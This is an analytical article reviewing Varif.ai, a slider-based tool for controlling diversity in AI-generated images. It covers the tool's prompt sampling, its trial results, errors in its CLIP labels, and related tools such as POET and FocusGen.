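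Users can edit the list of suggested labels. When the eight interviewees tried Varif.ai, the animator added "Peppa Pig" and "Looney Tunes" as image styles. But in a later trial, participants who were free to choose their own labels kept 86 per cent of the suggested ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the suggestions were good. It also means that users may well not add a group that the list leaves out.

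### How the sliders become prompts

To make a new set of $n$ images, the software takes the user's prompt $t_0$ and the share $p_a(v)$ that the user has set for each label $v$ of each attribute $a$. It then works as follows:

1. For each attribute $a$, draw one label at random, so that label $v$ has probability $p_a(v)$.
2. Add the drawn labels to the end of $t_0$.
3. Send the longer prompt to the image model and save the image.
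4. Repeat from step 1 until there are $n$ images.
5. Label the images with CLIP and redraw the charts.

One image of a doctor might come from a prompt ending with "ethnicity Black, gender woman", and the next from a prompt ending with "ethnicity Asian, gender man".

Random draws produce the requested shares only on average. When six ethnic labels are requested in equal shares, all six appear in only 27 per cent of sets of ten images and about 85 per cent of sets of 20, so a set of ten doctors meant to be balanced will usually lack at least one group. Assigning the labels in advance, as Nizam and Davis did, would avoid this problem.

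The software draws each attribute separately, so the probability of a combination is the product of the shares:

$$P(v_1, \dots, v_m) = \prod_{a=1}^{m} p_a(v_a)$$

If a user asks for 75 per cent women and 50 per cent hospitals, on average 37.5 per cent of the prompts will ask for a woman in a hospital. The prompts therefore don't link gender to workplace, which should help reduce stereotypes.

But it also prevents users from linking attributes when they want to. One participant wanted communal spaces that were crowded by day and empty at night. With crowd size and time of day each split equally, only half the prompts would have included one of those two combinations.

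The image model can also link attributes that the prompts treat as separate. When a participant varied the weather in pictures of friends in Scotland, the landscapes changed too. She liked the result, but such links can also reflect stereotypes, and a separate bar chart for each attribute would not show them. For example, the charts for nationality and expression could both look balanced even if every Italian woman smiled and every Gambian woman looked serious.

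Adding words to the end of a prompt doesn't tie them to a particular object. A textile designer who wanted colourful frogs added the attribute "vibrant colors" and got colourful backgrounds. Another participant had a similar problem with a tall building and solved it by renaming the attribute to "building color". Renaming may not always work, and prompts with many attributes can become too long for the image model to handle.

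### A trial with 20 people

For the main trial, Michelessa and colleagues recruited 20 people aged 21 to 33. Nine had never used an image generator, and the others had used one only a few times. Each person worked on one scenario: doctors for a children's book, birds for a school lesson, or cars for a poster.

Participants first did an open-ended task twice, once with Varif.ai and once with a plain text box, in an order that varied between participants. They then did two more tasks using only Varif.ai. In one, the researchers named the attributes to vary, which for images of doctors were gender, race, environment and image style. In the other, the researchers set exact shares, such as 75 per cent women and 70 per cent photographs.

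The main measure was span, which is roughly the distance from the average image to the most unusual ones in CLIP's embedding space.

| Images | Span | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, no changes by the user | 0.35 | – |
| Text box, open-ended task | 0.45 | 6.3 |
| Varif.ai, open-ended task | 0.65 | 10.2 |
| Varif.ai, attributes named | 0.80 | 8.2 |
| Varif.ai, exact shares set | 0.71 | 6.9 |

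Varif.ai did better than the text box on span (p < 0.0001), and the result didn't differ significantly between scenarios. However, the text box was a weak baseline because it used one prompt for the whole set, so a request for a variety of doctors could produce a crowd of different doctors in every image. This happened to at least one participant, who concluded that the AI hadn't understood the request.

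Much of the gain may therefore come from giving each image its own prompt. The trial didn't include a version of the tool that did this without charts, so its results don't show how much the checking contributed.

Naming the attributes raised span by about 0.14, more than the 0.10 that participants gained by rewriting the prompt in the text box. One person working on images of doctors said they hadn't thought of changing the background. This suggests that users struggle partly because they don't know what to vary. But everyone did the open-ended task first, then the one with named attributes, then the one with exact shares, so practice could explain part of the improvement. The researchers chose this order to avoid giving people ideas too early.

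Participants' images matched the targets better in the task with exact shares than in the open-ended task, with scores of 0.79 and 0.73. The score is an inverse of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but Michelessa and colleagues don't specify how they inverted it, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

The researchers interpret the extra time with Varif.ai as engagement, reasoning that inspired people may continue for longer and frustrated people may give up. Some participants did give up on the text box. But people did about the same number of rounds with both tools, 3.7 with Varif.ai and 3.5 with the text box, so each round took about 2.8 minutes with Varif.ai and 1.8 with the text box. They may have spent the extra minute reading charts and moving sliders. The difference in time (p = 0.019) was not significant at the researchers' own threshold of 0.01.

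The choice of image model probably also helped Varif.ai. SDXL Lightning is a distilled model whose plain images vary little, so it has plenty of room for improvement. When Khanuja and colleagues tested varied prompts on four models, the gains were largest on the two whose plain images were most alike. On their scale from 0 to 1, variety in the requested attribute rose by 0.26 on Qwen-Image and 0.25 on FLUX.2 [klein], but by only 0.14 and 0.15 on two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5.

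Varif.ai labels images with CLIP, and the researchers measured span with a larger version of CLIP. If both versions fail to detect the same feature, neither the chart nor the final score will reflect it.

### Automatic prompts gave more variety overall

The researchers also compared Varif.ai with two automatic methods: GPT-4o and Promptist, a language model trained to rewrite image prompts. They asked each method for diverse prompts for every scenario and ran 50 of its prompts on SDXL Lightning.

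Both automatic methods produced a higher span than most participants achieved in the open-ended task. A few participants did better for doctors and birds, and the best participant came close for cars. Each automatic method made only one set per scenario, so the results don't show how much its score would vary between attempts. Still, someone who just wants a wide range of images could get one from a language model faster than by adjusting the sliders.

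Varif.ai did better when the researchers measured specific attributes. For each scenario, they took the three attributes that participants had chosen most often and set a target of equal shares for five labels of each. Varif.ai's images matched these targets more closely than those from the automatic methods, most clearly for doctors and cars. The automatic methods did especially badly on doctors, scoring an average of 0.37.

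Both results can be true because span increases with any visible difference, while matching a target depends only on the chosen attributes. Ten doctors in the same office, five of them women, would match an equal split by gender but have a much smaller span than ten men in ten different settings. In tests by Khanuja and colleagues, the sampling method CADS showed a similar gap between overall variety and the variety requested.

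The comparison of targets favoured Varif.ai because only it received the target labels, so GPT-4o could match the target shares only by luck. When Nizam and Davis had GPT-4o plan a set of images around demographic groups, the results came close to equal thirds of light, medium and dark skin.

The trial therefore supports the claim that automatic diversification can't determine what kind of variety a user needs. It gives less support to the claim that users need sliders, since they might do just as well by typing the proportions they want into a chatbot.

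One author labelled all the images for this comparison and may have known which method made them. Labels such as a doctor's ethnicity involve judgement, so several labellers who didn't know the source of each image would have been better.

### When the chart is wrong

Some of the eight interviewees noticed that the charts didn't match the images. The textile designer's chart kept showing most of her frogs as green when they weren't, and she suspected that CLIP was responding to the grass.

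To see how much such errors matter, Michelessa and colleagues picked 12 attributes and made 20 images for each, with equal shares for every label. The first author labelled the images by hand. The researchers then calculated how closely each set matched the equal shares, once with CLIP's labels and once with the hand labels.

The less accurate CLIP was on an attribute, the further its chart was from equal shares (slope 0.76, p < 0.001). In the hand labels, distance from equal shares was not significantly related to CLIP's accuracy (slope 0.18). CLIP's mistakes therefore distorted the chart but didn't measurably affect the images, although a test with only 12 attributes could have missed a moderate effect.

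One would expect this from the design of the test, because the researchers fixed the shares in advance and made each set in a single round, so CLIP's labels could not affect the images. In ordinary use, CLIP's errors can affect the images because the user makes changes in response to the chart. Suppose a user wants 20 per cent of the frogs to be green and already has that share, but the chart shows 60 per cent. The user would reduce the share of green and could end up with almost no green frogs. The textile designer did something similar. After balancing the colours and still seeing too many green frogs, she made green a minority.

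So the test shows that a user who sets the shares once and ignores the chart can still get a good mix, but not that repeated checking and correcting works when the labels are wrong.

### Later tools that let users choose what varies

Nobody seems to have repeated the Varif.ai trial with a larger group or another image model, but researchers have since tested similar ideas.

The tool most similar to Varif.ai is by Khanuja and colleagues, and it lets users describe what should vary in their own words. It can also use a model to suggest attributes from the images, whereas Varif.ai bases its suggestions on the prompt alone. In a trial of Khanuja and colleagues' tool with 58 people, 89 per cent found asking for variations more useful than accepting the image model's plain output. Separate raters scored the sets on how much they varied as requested. The tool's sets averaged 7.4 to 8.3 out of 10,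 depending on the image model, compared with 2.4 to 3.9 for plain sets.

These results are stronger evidence than the Varif.ai trial that people can get the variety they ask for, because human raters judged the images and the tests covered four image models. But the tool has only one slider, for the overall strength of variation, and doesn't let users set shares. About half the participants found the slider poorly calibrated. One participant couldn't make a chef's race and gender vary a lot while the outfit varied only a little. Another asked for different races but got two Asian women. Varif.ai's separate sliders would have suited both requests better, though its random draws can also repeat a label.

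*Semantic Browsing* (Dorfman, Vishnevsky and colleagues, 2026) organises a gallery of images around named choices. A vision-language model plans the variations in text before the image model draws anything, so each difference between images corresponds to a decision the user can understand.

Not every tool of this kind has increased variety. *Brief2Design* (2026), a study of a prompt-based tool for graphic design, found no significant difference in image diversity between the systems it compared. It had only seven pairs of results for one type of task and eight for the other, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Prompt diversity did differ significantly in some comparisons, which suggests that changes in the prompts don't always carry over to the images.

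### People who never look

The fourth premise of the argument for user-side tools is that users can judge and correct a set of images if they can see its make-up. Varif.ai shows the make-up only for attributes that the user adds. If a user doesn't think to add ethnicity, they won't see a chart of it, and the doctors in their images will stay white.

One objection is that the tool is opt-in, and the people whose images most need correcting are often the least likely to use it. Designers who already worry about who is missing from a set will check for it and fix it, while others will keep the default. The people left out of the images can't use the tool on the designer's behalf.

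The Varif.ai studies give this some support. When the eight interviewees tried the tool, some struggled to diversify their images without guidance but didn't use the button that suggests attributes. People in the same group had said earlier that they valued suggestions. The evidence is weak because they had only half an hour and most were making pictures of things like frogs and buildings.

In the main trial, participants working on images of doctors mostly chose social attributes such as gender and race. Two of them reduced the share of stereotypical images to compensate for the model's defaults. But these participants knew that diversity was the goal because the researchers had explained the study's purpose beforehand, and someone making a clinic's brochure on a deadline wouldn't get that reminder.

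Khanuja and colleagues collected requests that are closer to ordinary use. Three people saw images for the prompt "people sitting at a table with laptops and books". One asked for different laptops and camera angles, another wanted the people to do different things, and only the third asked for different ethnicities. So some users, but not all, ask for demographic diversity without being prompted.

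In *FocusGen*, Choi, Zou and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection on behalf of designers, arguing that users who choose what to vary explore only what they already know to look for. To address this, they use a bank of 1,000 simulated people built from census data and invented life stories. A language model plays each person, answers questions about that person's taste and then directs a separate image.

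In five design tasks, image sets made this way had an average CLIP distance of 0.19, compared with 0.12 when a generic assistant directed the images, and people also judged these sets more varied. Real people who answered the same kind of open-ended questions produced even more variety, at 0.26.

Simulated people can also introduce stereotypes. When two designers changed the gender of the simulated people advising on a mascot for a beauty fair, robots appeared among the designs for the first time. One of the designers found this revealing, but Choi, Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it may reflect a stereotype in the model rather than real people's tastes.

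A simpler answer to the opt-in objection is to chart apparent gender, age and ethnicity automatically whenever a set contains people. Users who never request a chart would still see these. However, the developer would have to choose which attributes to include, and users might miss other gaps, such as the absence of wheelchair users.

The best reply goes further and has the software find what the images have in common. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *POET*, built a tool that does this in three stages:

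1. It makes ten images from the user's prompt and searches for words that match all of them, using CLIP to score the match. For "An ancient artist is composing a piece of work", the words included "experienced", "beard" and "writing".
2. GPT-4o writes new prompts that vary these shared features, such as one with a young Egyptian woman.
3. The software scores each new prompt and keeps the best.

If $t_0$ is the user's prompt, $t_1$ is the list of shared features, and $I$ is the image from a new prompt $t$, the score is:

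$$F(t) = \mathrm{sim}(t_0, I) - \mathrm{sim}(t_1, I) + \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(t, t_0)$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is CLIP similarity. A prompt scores well if its image fits what the user asked for but lacks the features that the first ten images shared. The weight $\lambda$ controls how close the new prompt must stay to the original.

Across 1,000 prompts, the tool raised the average distance between images from the same prompt from 0.24 to 0.48. Asking GPT-4o for variations without first finding the shared features raised it to 0.41, so finding those features accounted for less than a third of the gain. In a trial with 28 people, participants rated pairs of images from the tool as 1.9 to 3.0 points more different, on a seven-point scale, than pairs from the plain model. They were also more satisfied with the tool's images.

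This answers much of the objection, because the user doesn't have to know what is missing or ask for it. But the user still chooses which images to keep, and the trial showed that people can be selective about which kinds of variety they consider. Participants noticed gender, race and age in advertisements for coffee machines, but some judged variety in pictures of apartments mainly by the lighting. Some also preferred conventional images. One woman designing a game character said she would probably choose a male-looking superhero because it would appeal to more people.

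The version of the tool that adapts to each user could make such preferences last. Han and colleagues had it learn from each person's favourite and least favourite images, including the age and ethnicity of the people in them. Participants reached a result they liked in 1.35 fewer rounds with it than with a personalised version of the plain model. But if a user kept choosing conventional superheroes, the tool could also learn to produce the default again.
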